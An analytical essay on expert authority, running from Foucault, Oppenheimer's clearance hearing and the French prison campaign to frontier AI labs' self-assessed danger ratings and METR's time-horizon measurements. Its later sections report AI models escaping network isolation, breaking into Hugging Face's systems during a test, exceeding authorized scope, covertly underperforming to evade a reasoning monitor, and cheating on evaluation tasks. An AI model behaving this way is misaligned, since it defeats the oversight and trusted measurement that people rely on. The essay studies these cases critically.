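Foucault's explanation, that Oppenheimer was persecuted for his knowledge, works better if "knowledge" means recognized expertise. Diana Trilling's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954) estimated that the dispute over weapons policy took up some two-thirds of the hearing transcript. The charge letter called him the most experienced and most powerful opponent of the hydrogen bomb, and a novelist with the same opinions would have had no clearance to lose. The failed attempts at compromise also support this reading. Oppenheimer's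 clearance was due to expire at the end of June 1954, and his lawyer proposed that the Commission restore it and simply not consult him until then. The Commission's chairman, Strauss, and its general manager refused. Strauss was willing to have the charges withdrawn if Oppenheimer resigned, but Oppenheimer rejected that as an admission of guilt. Both sides seem to have cared more about his standing as a trusted adviser than about a few months' access to documents.

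Foucault left out a good deal, however. Oppenheimer had lied to a security officer, and a commission with no interest in his advice might still have held that against him. Strauss had disliked him for years, and Oppenheimer had humiliated him at a congressional hearing in 1949. Strauss chose the members of the board and had the FBI listen to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Eisenhower's staff feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy, then at the height of his campaign against Communists in government, would use the affair against them. Rivalry and party politics would explain a good part of the affair even if Oppenheimer had been an administrator instead of a physicist.

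Foucault's contrast between knowledge and "general discourse" also fits the charges against Oppenheimer badly. They listed his moral objection to the hydrogen bomb first, ahead of his doubts about whether it would work. His opponents took offense at a general moral argument from a man whose technical authority made others listen. Foucault partly recognized this when he said that the atomic scientist's discourse could also be that of the universal, but he then attributed the persecution only to Oppenheimer's expert knowledge.

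The American Institute of Physics printed a protest in its magazine *Physics Today* warning that advisers would learn to give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". According to the magazine Distillations, the sociologist Charles Thorpe thinks the outcome taught scientists that they were expected to be technical experts and leave moral and political questions to others. The government's lawyer, Roger Robb, had argued much the same at the hearing. As Physics World's *What the movie Oppenheimer can teach today's politicians about scientific advice* summarizes him, scientists develop tools and politicians use them. Foucault defined the intellectual, in the political sense, as a person who uses his knowledge and competence in political struggles, which Robb's rule would have forbidden Oppenheimer to do.

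In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules, but she did not rule on the merits of the case. Oppenheimer had died in 1967.

### The prison campaign

Foucault had tried a different kind of intervention himself. In February 1971 he, the editor Jean-Marie Domenach and the historian Pierre Vidal-Naquet announced the Groupe d'information sur les prisons, or prisons information group. Its members gave questionnaires to families waiting to visit prisoners, and the families helped get the forms inside. The questions covered subjects such as food, heating, visits and punishments. The group published the answers in pamphlets under the title *Intolérable* and proposed no plan of reform.

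Prison staff could contribute as well. After a revolt at the prison of Toul in December 1971, its psychiatrist, Edith Rose, described in public what she had seen there, including prisoners guards had tied to their beds for days, and Foucault publicized her account. She was a psychiatrist, like the experts whose court reports he read aloud in 1975, and her word carried weight for the same reason theirs did, but she used it to report on her employer. On 17 January 1972 the campaigners demonstrated in the Place Vendôme in Paris, where the Ministry of Justice stands. A photograph published with Deleuze's seminar *January 7, 1986* shows the philosopher Gilles Deleuze there with Foucault and Sartre.

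Deleuze and Foucault explained the idea behind the group that March, in a conversation published in English as *Intellectuals and power*. Deleuze said the group aimed to create conditions in which prisoners themselves could speak. He denied that Foucault was applying a theory of confinement to real prisons. He described theory and practice as "relays", in which a theory runs into an obstacle that only action can get past, and action in turn raises questions for theory. He credited Foucault with teaching "the indignity of speaking for others".

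Foucault said that since the upheaval of May 1968 intellectuals had discovered that the masses knew their own situation perfectly well and could express it. But a system of power blocked and invalidated their knowledge, and intellectuals were among its agents, partly because they claimed to be everyone's conscience. He thought they should struggle against that system where it made use of them. Prisoners had their own theory of prisons and justice, which Foucault thought mattered more than any theory about delinquents. The authorities and their friends in reform groups had held a monopoly on speaking about prison conditions, and a prisoner or prison doctor who spoke out broke it, at least for a time. Foucault, like Oppenheimer, saw secrecy as the main obstacle, but the prison group bypassed officials, while Oppenheimer had wanted them to release facts.

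Foucault and Deleuze were hopeful that the small prison campaign could spread. Fewer than 100,000 people a year passed through French prisons, yet Foucault was surprised at how easily others understood the prisoners. He thought struggles in different places would connect, without needing a party or general theory to join them, because they opposed the same system of power. Deleuze added that even the most trivial demand led people to want to blow up the whole system.

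By 1976 Foucault had given up much of this. The group had dissolved itself at the end of 1972, and former prisoners had carried on with their own organization. In *Truth and Power* he wrote that the struggle over prisons had developed "in solitary", among social workers and ex-prisoners, which separated it from forces that could have helped it grow. Its supporters had adopted a naive ideology from nineteenth-century anarchism, in which the criminal was both an innocent victim and a pure rebel. Most people, he argued, had good reason to reject this view, and because the authorities also kept the fear of criminals alive, the public put up with stronger police and courts.

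The diagnosis is plausible, but Foucault offered no evidence for it beyond his own experience. It is also hard to reconcile with what he had said four years earlier. If the prisoners' own discourse is what matters in the end, it is odd for a philosopher to dismiss what some former prisoners were saying as a "monotonous, lyrical little chant". He had to judge whether they were right, a task he and Deleuze had seemed to give up.

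### Dangers, and a position that has three parts

The prison campaign led Foucault to list the risks that a specific intellectual runs. Such an intellectual may never get beyond the immediate demands of one sector, or may be manipulated by the parties or trade unions that control a local struggle. Above all, he may lack the general strategy or outside support needed to develop the struggle, and so may win only a few small groups of followers. Foucault concluded that people should reconsider the specific intellectual's role but not abandon it. He cited the important results of local struggles in psychiatry, but did not list them.

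His answer to the danger of isolation is an account of what makes the position "specific". It has three parts:

- The intellectual's class position, whether he serves capitalism as a member of the lower middle class or is an "organic" intellectual of the workers, Antonio Gramsci's term for thinkers who come out of a class and organize it.
- His conditions of life and work, including his field of research, his place in a laboratory, university or hospital, and the demands that he accepts or resists there.
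- The politics of truth in his society, meaning the rules that give certain kinds of statement their standing.

The first two would leave a prison psychiatrist's complaint as a matter for her union or her profession, but the third explains how it can matter elsewhere. Edith Rose had seen what happened in the prison at Toul because she worked there, and because she was a doctor, newspapers could not dismiss her as they might have dismissed a prisoner. If people asked why they had believed her and not the prisoners, they were questioning the rules by which their society decides whom to believe. Foucault thought a local struggle could have effects beyond a single sector in this way.

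By the same argument, Foucault thought that working for the state or a company does not disqualify an expert. He answered three objections to taking the specific intellectual seriously. The first was that the intellectual's subject was too specialized to concern the masses, but Foucault said they were already aware of it and implicated in it. The second was that the intellectual spread a scientific ideology, which Foucault said was not always true and mattered less than the effects of true discourse. The third was that the intellectual served the interests of the state or of capital. Foucault agreed, but said this also showed "the strategic position he occupies". He expected the role to grow in importance for nuclear scientists, pharmacologists and computer experts, a group that would now include AI researchers.

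This shows that experts inside institutions deserve attention, but not that anyone should trust them. The psychiatrists who wrote court reports also held a strategic position, and they used it to extend punishment. Oppenheimer's position let him argue against the hydrogen bomb, but the government could revoke it. Foucault's account identifies the people whose cooperation an institution needs, but leaves open whether they will ever refuse to cooperate.

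### Can anyone avoid speaking for others?

The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak began her essay *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988) with an attack on the 1972 conversation. By the "subaltern" she meant people so far from power that others do not recognise what they say as speech that counts. She separated two senses of "represent", for which Marx had used two German words: to stand in for someone, as a delegate does, and to portray someone. She argued that Deleuze conflated the two when he said that representation no longer existed. In her view, an intellectual who refuses to act as the workers' delegate still portrays them when he declares that they know their own interests, and he hides his own part in the portrayal. She also objected that Foucault and Deleuze spoke of "the workers' struggle" as if it were one thing and ignored the division of labour between rich and poor countries.

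Her most painful example is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. She belonged to an armed group fighting for Indian independence and could not bring herself to carry out an assassination. She waited until she was menstruating so that nobody would think she had killed herself over an illicit pregnancy, but members of her family still attributed her death to a love affair. The people around her had no way of hearing what she had tried to make clear.

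Spivak's objection is stronger against Foucault's theory than against the prison campaign. Foucault said that a system of power invalidated prisoners' speech, which is close to Spivak's own point, and the questionnaires were a practical response to it. But someone had to write the questions, choose among the answers and lend the pamphlets a famous name. Even in the conversation with Deleuze, Foucault told the story of a forty-year-old woman whose jailers had punished her with a meal of dry bread, and then explained what was striking about it, which is representation in Spivak's second sense. The campaign could have kept its methods and dropped the claim that nobody was representing anyone.

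Foucault kept trying to give up the other half of the old role, saying what is good. *Power, Moral Values, and the Intellectual* (Foucault and Bess, 1988) is an interview from November 1980 in which he told Michael Bess, then a graduate student at Berkeley, that he was neither a prophet nor an organizer and did not want to tell people what to do. He said that intellectuals had been saying what is good for two thousand years, with catastrophic consequences, and that people were only too glad to be told. He thought it would be better if people shouted about how bad things were. In his view, intellectuals should offer analyses of reality, and people should use these to work out together what was good for them.

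He departed from this in the same interview, when he called himself a moralist, named refusal, curiosity and innovation as his values, and said that "the only ethics you can have" about the exercise of power is the freedom of others. That claim about what is good applies to everyone. Colin Gordon, who edited the English collection *Power/Knowledge* (1980), thought it wrong to place Foucault in the line of Voltaire, Zola and Sartre. But he also admired the force of Foucault's articles against the guillotine, and an argument against the death penalty is hard to limit to one sector.

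Edward Said, the Palestinian-American literary critic, defended the older role in the BBC's Reith Lectures of 1993, published the next year as *Representations of the Intellectual*. He discussed Foucault's distinction and worried that specialization and the rewards of official expertise make people timid. He wanted the intellectual to be an outsider and an amateur, who acts out of care for a subject rather than a career and holds his own government to the same standards of justice as any other. Foucault's expert is supposed to use his competence politically, so he is not the obedient professional whom Said feared. Still, Oppenheimer, who had given the same lectures forty years earlier, illustrates Said's point, since his influence depended on a clearance that his opponents could take away. Groves and Lawrence illustrate a drawback of Said's alternative. Once they were on the outside, they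 were free to say what they liked about Soviet weapons, and what they said was wrong.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu tried to combine the universal and the specific intellectual. In *The Corporatism of the Universal* (1989) he argued that an intellectual must belong to a field, such as science or literature, that runs by its own rules, independent of church, state and market, and must be willing to use the authority earned there in politics. His model was Zola, whom Foucault saw as a novelist borrowing bad science. Bourdieu thought Zola's independence as a writer gave his accusation its weight. He therefore wanted intellectuals to defend the independence of their fields together, and he later called for a "collective intellectual" in which specific intellectuals, in Foucault's sense, would pool what they knew.

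This addresses the isolation that Foucault saw in the prison campaign, and it gives experts a reason to care about one another's working conditions. But it assumes that a field can be independent enough to have its own authority, and nuclear physics in 1954 was not. American physicists had their own societies and journals, but the state owned the secrets and the weapons laboratories. Many physicists protested when Oppenheimer lost his clearance, but their protests did not restore it.

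## Frontier labs that rate the danger of their own models

The American government could end Oppenheimer's influence because it owned the laboratories and the secrets, but in frontier AI the owner is usually a company. OpenAI builds its models, runs most of the tests of what they can do, rates their danger from the results, and publishes its conclusions in a system card. On 1 September 2026 it announced that its new model GPT-6 Astra was the first it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Within days, news outlets and a foreign government's security team had passed the rating on to readers who could not repeat the tests.

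### A threshold written in advance

OpenAI rates its models under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a company policy on abilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly adds to an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it.

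OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (those the software's makers do not yet know about) of every level of severity in many hardened critical systems, meaning systems with extra defences against attack. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Next to this definition, OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

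A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It may recommend approving a release, running further tests or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversees the decision.

In Foucault's terms, these people are the "instances" that sort true statements from false ones. The threshold sets the question they have to answer, much as the ministerial circulars set the question a French court asked its psychiatrist. Whether Astra is "Critical" depends on its abilities, such as whether it can break into a web browser, but also on where OpenAI drew the line and who decides that a model has crossed it.

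### The evidence about Astra

OpenAI published its evidence in two documents, *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine used in web browsers, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra's training data could have included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws.

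The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts, who set Astra to attack a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It took under 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI withheld the names of both products because many copies may still be unpatched.

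Irregular, an outside security company, confirmed part of this. It gave Astra 226 challenges that required finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successful attacks affected browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

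Irregular's results strongly support the claim that Astra's abilities had jumped, but not the claim about hardened targets, which both of OpenAI's conditions require. The only public evidence for that claim is OpenAI's account of its own experiments. Those experiments also fall short of the written definition, because they showed success against one browser and one operating system, not "many" systems. OpenAI argued that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and it wrote that it "believes" Astra meets the threshold. This is a sensible way to decide, because rating a model too low could do more harm than rating it too high, but the rating is still a judgment that goes beyond the measurements.

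### From the decision to the headlines

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received a confidential Safeguards Report and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public release. OpenAI published a summary of the report in the system card, which it continued to edit after the launch. On 9 September it expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and added that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. On 22 September it corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test incorrectly.

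The press turned a statement about ability into one about risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk. On 4 September ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency response team, wrote that OpenAI had put Astra at its highest "risk level" and that organizations needed to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. It also repeated the 100% score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI itself thought might be inflated.

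OpenAI had rated what Astra could do with the right tools and access, and concluded that its safeguards made the remaining risk low enough for release. A more capable model is not always riskier, because a very capable model with good safeguards may do less harm than a weaker one with none. ThaiCERT's warning was still reasonable, since other developers may soon have models as capable as Astra. But by issuing it, ThaiCERT gave OpenAI's rating the standing of a public body's advice without adding any evidence.

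### "Cannot rule out", "treating as High", "does not cross"

Before it rated Astra "Critical", OpenAI wrote on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached that threshold. The tests no longer showed that Astra was below the threshold, though it might still have been. Even so, OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted the files that contain the trained model, and monitored every use in which Astra acted on its own. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

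The promise to halt development, the framework's strictest rule, never clearly came into force. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical. When it did, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient. It had paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August, while continuing smaller work under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for tightening its safeguards: the preliminary evidence about Astra, and a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day that post appeared, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework itself. These events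 show that a company that decides when a threshold has been reached also decides when the duties attached to it begin. They do not show bad faith, and OpenAI took many of these steps before its own definition required them.

In biology OpenAI used different wording, saying it was "treating" Astra as High. A model meets the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons. For the card, OpenAI compared Astra's scores on four sets of laboratory questions with those of experts, and did not test novices. Astra passed the mark on three. One was a 60-question test of practical know-how, on which it answered only 63% of the questions correctly against a mark of 80%. OpenAI counted Astra's many refusals as correct answers so as not to underestimate the model, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI also said that two of the three tests Astra passed might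 have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

"Treating as High" commits OpenAI to applying the full set of High safeguards, as if Astra could help a novice, without asserting that it can. But elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI wrote that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, and anyone who quotes that sentence reports a precaution as a finding.

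A rating below a danger threshold triggers no further requirements, so it is the rating a company gains most from and outsiders have most reason to check. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, its level for help making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the level for novel ones. It also found that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers and had not brought about "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI. A model could speed up research considerably without meeting that description. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is more exact. One of its tests is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for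 several months.

Anthropic called the risk from Opus 5's alignment "very low". It reasoned that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model it had already given that rating. Relying on the earlier rating saves work, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. Later events can also make such a judgment less certain. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed one of its assessments to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

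A negative rating is also unreliable if the model did not try. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system checked Astra's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment does not show that Astra would underperform without being told to. OpenAI nevertheless rated Astra below High for self-improvement, partly because Astra scored below the threshold on a test of finding bugs in research code.

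### What nobody outside has checked

Outside testers evaluated only some parts of Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found gains on several biology tasks and recorded its highest scores so far on a virology test. The UK AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it had little time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors. For self-improvement, the card contains only five kinds of test, all run by OpenAI.

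Anthropic has gone furthest in having its models rate their own work. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings. That may be the only practical way to classify so much work, and a company that wanted to look cautious would be unlikely to publish such a rise. But the index is too high if the models overrate contributions like their own, and outsiders can't tell from the total whether the models mistook human direction for routine work.

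A lab's human judges are also a small sample. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post about the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's tests could no longer clearly rule out the next level of autonomy. In one test, the model made a task run 427 times faster, above the threshold of 100. Anthropic then based its finding that Opus 4.6 stayed below the next level mainly on a survey of 16 people at the company and on general impressions.

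The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. People may then struggle to understand or verify the oversight system.

Written policies do little to make up for the missing checks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure what companies promise, not what they do, and a young field would probably score badly against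 the standards of nuclear power. But a company that adopted the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 54%, so the field's youth does not fully explain the low scores.

The policies still have legal weight. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million for each violation, although nobody yet knows what would count as one. In Foucault's terms, the state has attached a sanction to the company's own statements, so a lab can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less in its framework.

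Some of the labs' claims can be checked more rigorously. When a lab says its model has found a zero-day flaw, the people who maintain the software can find out whether the flaw exists. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November 2026 that OpenAI had used that model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had classed them as high in severity and begun to release fixes. Mozilla had no reason to flatter OpenAI. No outside party can confirm in the same way that a model lacks an ability or is well aligned. OpenAI has started to admit assessors to fill some of this gap, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organizations, including METR, that will work inside the company.

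### Does a danger rating help the company that issues it?

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers defended themselves by casting doubt on evidence of harm, while AI companies, he argued, stress future catastrophe. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed kept to it. Politicians had been discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. By that September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of extinction and praising voluntary rules written by the industry, and she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He thought it more likely that executives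 had seen how well the story worked than that they had planned it in secret meetings.

The sequence of events is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of motive. Policymakers may also have changed their minds because ChatGPT, released in late 2022, showed them what language models could do. Kayser-Bril's point about attention fits the frameworks better. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Discrimination by an automated system will rarely meet these criteria. OpenAI does test its models for other harms, including in their answers to users at risk of self-harm, but it has no capability threshold for these harms that would stop a model's development.

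The charge that danger ratings help sell models is harder to test on the Astra rating, because the same result is both evidence of danger and a selling point. A model that breaks into hardened browsers is valuable to anyone paid to defend them, so security customers have reason to want a model with the highest danger rating. In November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted security customers, and the announcement included the number of flaws the model had found.

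Other disclosures reflect badly on the product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's launch, reported that people could monitor Astra's reasoning less reliably than its predecessor's. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope it was authorized to work in. Because this news came out through a newspaper, it is better evidence that the tests set OpenAI back than that the company was open about them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI itself disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) that on 20 September a research model in training had used a configuration flaw to get around its network isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models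 for 11 days.

A company that wanted only to advertise its power would not hold back a model for disobedience, since customers do not pay for an assistant that exceeds its instructions. Safeguards were also expensive, with Constantin putting the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. These costs count against the claim that the warnings are only for show. They do not show that the labs have set their thresholds correctly, and a company can gain from a true warning. OpenAI may also have benefited from the measures, since after the Hugging Face incident it had reputational and legal reasons to be seen to act.

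### Words from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research organization, object to the vocabulary. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they draw a comparison with nuclear power and the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis after serving on the Manhattan Project. Starr separated the role of experts, who estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would harm, from that of a democratic society, which decides through its representatives and regulators how much of that risk it will bear. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

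The two researchers argue that AI labs have taken over both jobs, using talk of an arms race and of existential risk to justify it. They call the result "safety revisionism". Companies borrow terms such as "safety", "red-teaming" and "safety cases" from established engineering and defence practice but give them looser meanings. Readers may then assume that an AI model has had the kind of scrutiny a nuclear reactor gets.

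OpenAI's framework supports much of this. A capability threshold describes what a model can do without giving a probability of harm, and OpenAI undertakes to "sufficiently minimize" risk without giving a figure for what is sufficient. Stelling and colleagues, using a different list of criteria, found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Labs also use different terms, so a reader cannot match one company's rating to another's. Anthropic has CB-1 and CB-2, while Google DeepMind (2025) has "critical capability levels", to which it added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026. In November OpenAI adopted safety cases for training, which IT之家 describes as a demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout the process. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, so it must define "acceptable".

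The comparison with reactors has limits. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from long records, but nobody has such records for a model that did not exist six months earlier, and an attacker who chooses how to misuse it does not behave like a random fault. A numerical limit might therefore give a false impression of precision. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military systems, whose buyers can specify their purpose, whereas OpenAI releases Astra for almost any use. They also fear that talk of extreme risk will lower safety standards, but at OpenAI the Critical rating led to tighter ones, at least for Astra.

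Starr's division of labour does not depend on his numbers, though. A lab could keep reporting what its model can do, with outsiders checking the tests, while a legislature or regulator decided which abilities are too dangerous to release and what evidence of safeguards is enough. For Astra, OpenAI's leadership made those decisions as well.

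## METR's time horizon: how one measurement became a common reference

Starr's division of labour depends on outsiders who can check a lab's tests, and METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is one of the few organizations that do so regularly. It runs models from competing companies on the same tasks and reports the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This puts a model from 2019 and one from 2026 on the same scale, in a familiar unit. Labs, officials, forecasters and journalists now quote the time horizon when they argue about how fast AI is improving.

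### How METR arrives at a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which begins with 170 tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task rated at 56 minutes is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, and write a program that applies them. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

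The researchers then timed people on the tasks. Most of these people had attended leading universities, and they had an average of about five years' relevant experience. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the rating is two hours. Failed attempts do not affect the rating. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so a hard task's rating reflects only the people who could do it. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable timings and estimated the length themselves.

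Each model attempted each task about eight times, using a program that let it run commands and use tools, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, which gives a model's chance of success on a task of any length. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's 50% horizon is *h* hours, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever β is.

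Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. With *h* = 2 and β = 1, the formula gives exactly these results. The model's 50% horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% horizon is half an hour. This fourfold gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

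METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its current figures, explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can work for two hours without help.

### From doubling time to yearly growth

Kwa and colleagues plotted 50% horizons against models' release dates and found that the horizons had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. They had doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. This is equivalent to growing by a factor of about 3.4 per year (2 to the power 365/207).

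In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and found that the time horizon of models released since 2024 had doubled every 89 days, or grown about 17-fold a year. After two years, a one-hour horizon would reach between 11 and 12 hours at the slower rate and nearly 300 hours at the faster one.

The starting date accounts for much of the difference. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019, or growth of about 7 times and 3.6 times a year. If progress sped up in 2024, a later start should give a shorter doubling time. But a short period contains few models and gives more weight to the newest ones, whose horizons are the least certain. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the long trend more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy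 raises every model's result and leaves the slope almost unchanged.

### What counts as a success

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, and found that it often cheated, getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. R&D World, a trade magazine, reported that METR had seen the model's unedited reasoning and had detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours, where the upper bound is more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the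 same person in boots.

The arithmetic shows why the results differ so much. Suppose the invented model's results on half-hour and two-hour tasks stay the same, and only the share of eight-hour attempts that count as successes changes. An ordinary logistic fit, with equal numbers of attempts at each length, gives these horizons:

| Success on eight-hour tasks | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 hours |
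| 50% | about 5 hours |
| 70% | about 145 hours |

As success on the longest tasks approaches success on the shortest, the curve flattens and crosses 50% at a task length far beyond any in the set. The horizon then depends on a few long tasks and on the people who decide whether the model really completed them. METR uses other AI models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers decide how to score them.

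METR's usual rule is reasonable, because a model that tampers with its test has not done the work. But the rule may understate ability, since the model might have completed some of the same tasks without tampering. METR called none of the three numbers a robust measurement. To judge GPT-5.6 Sol, it also used benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in earlier measurements.

Foucault's officials still had to find out the price of grain, but once someone had chosen how to count cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, there was much less left to find out. The measure is still not arbitrary, because METR applied several rules to the same data, got very different results, and declined to endorse any of them.

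Smaller technical decisions also change the results. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values when there is little data. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. METR also warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models approached the limit of its tasks. The January update to Time Horizon 1.1, which used more tasks and new testing software, had a larger effect. It raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from about 137 minutes to 214, an increase of over 50%.

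The human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) noted that researchers had guessed these times more often than they had measured them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

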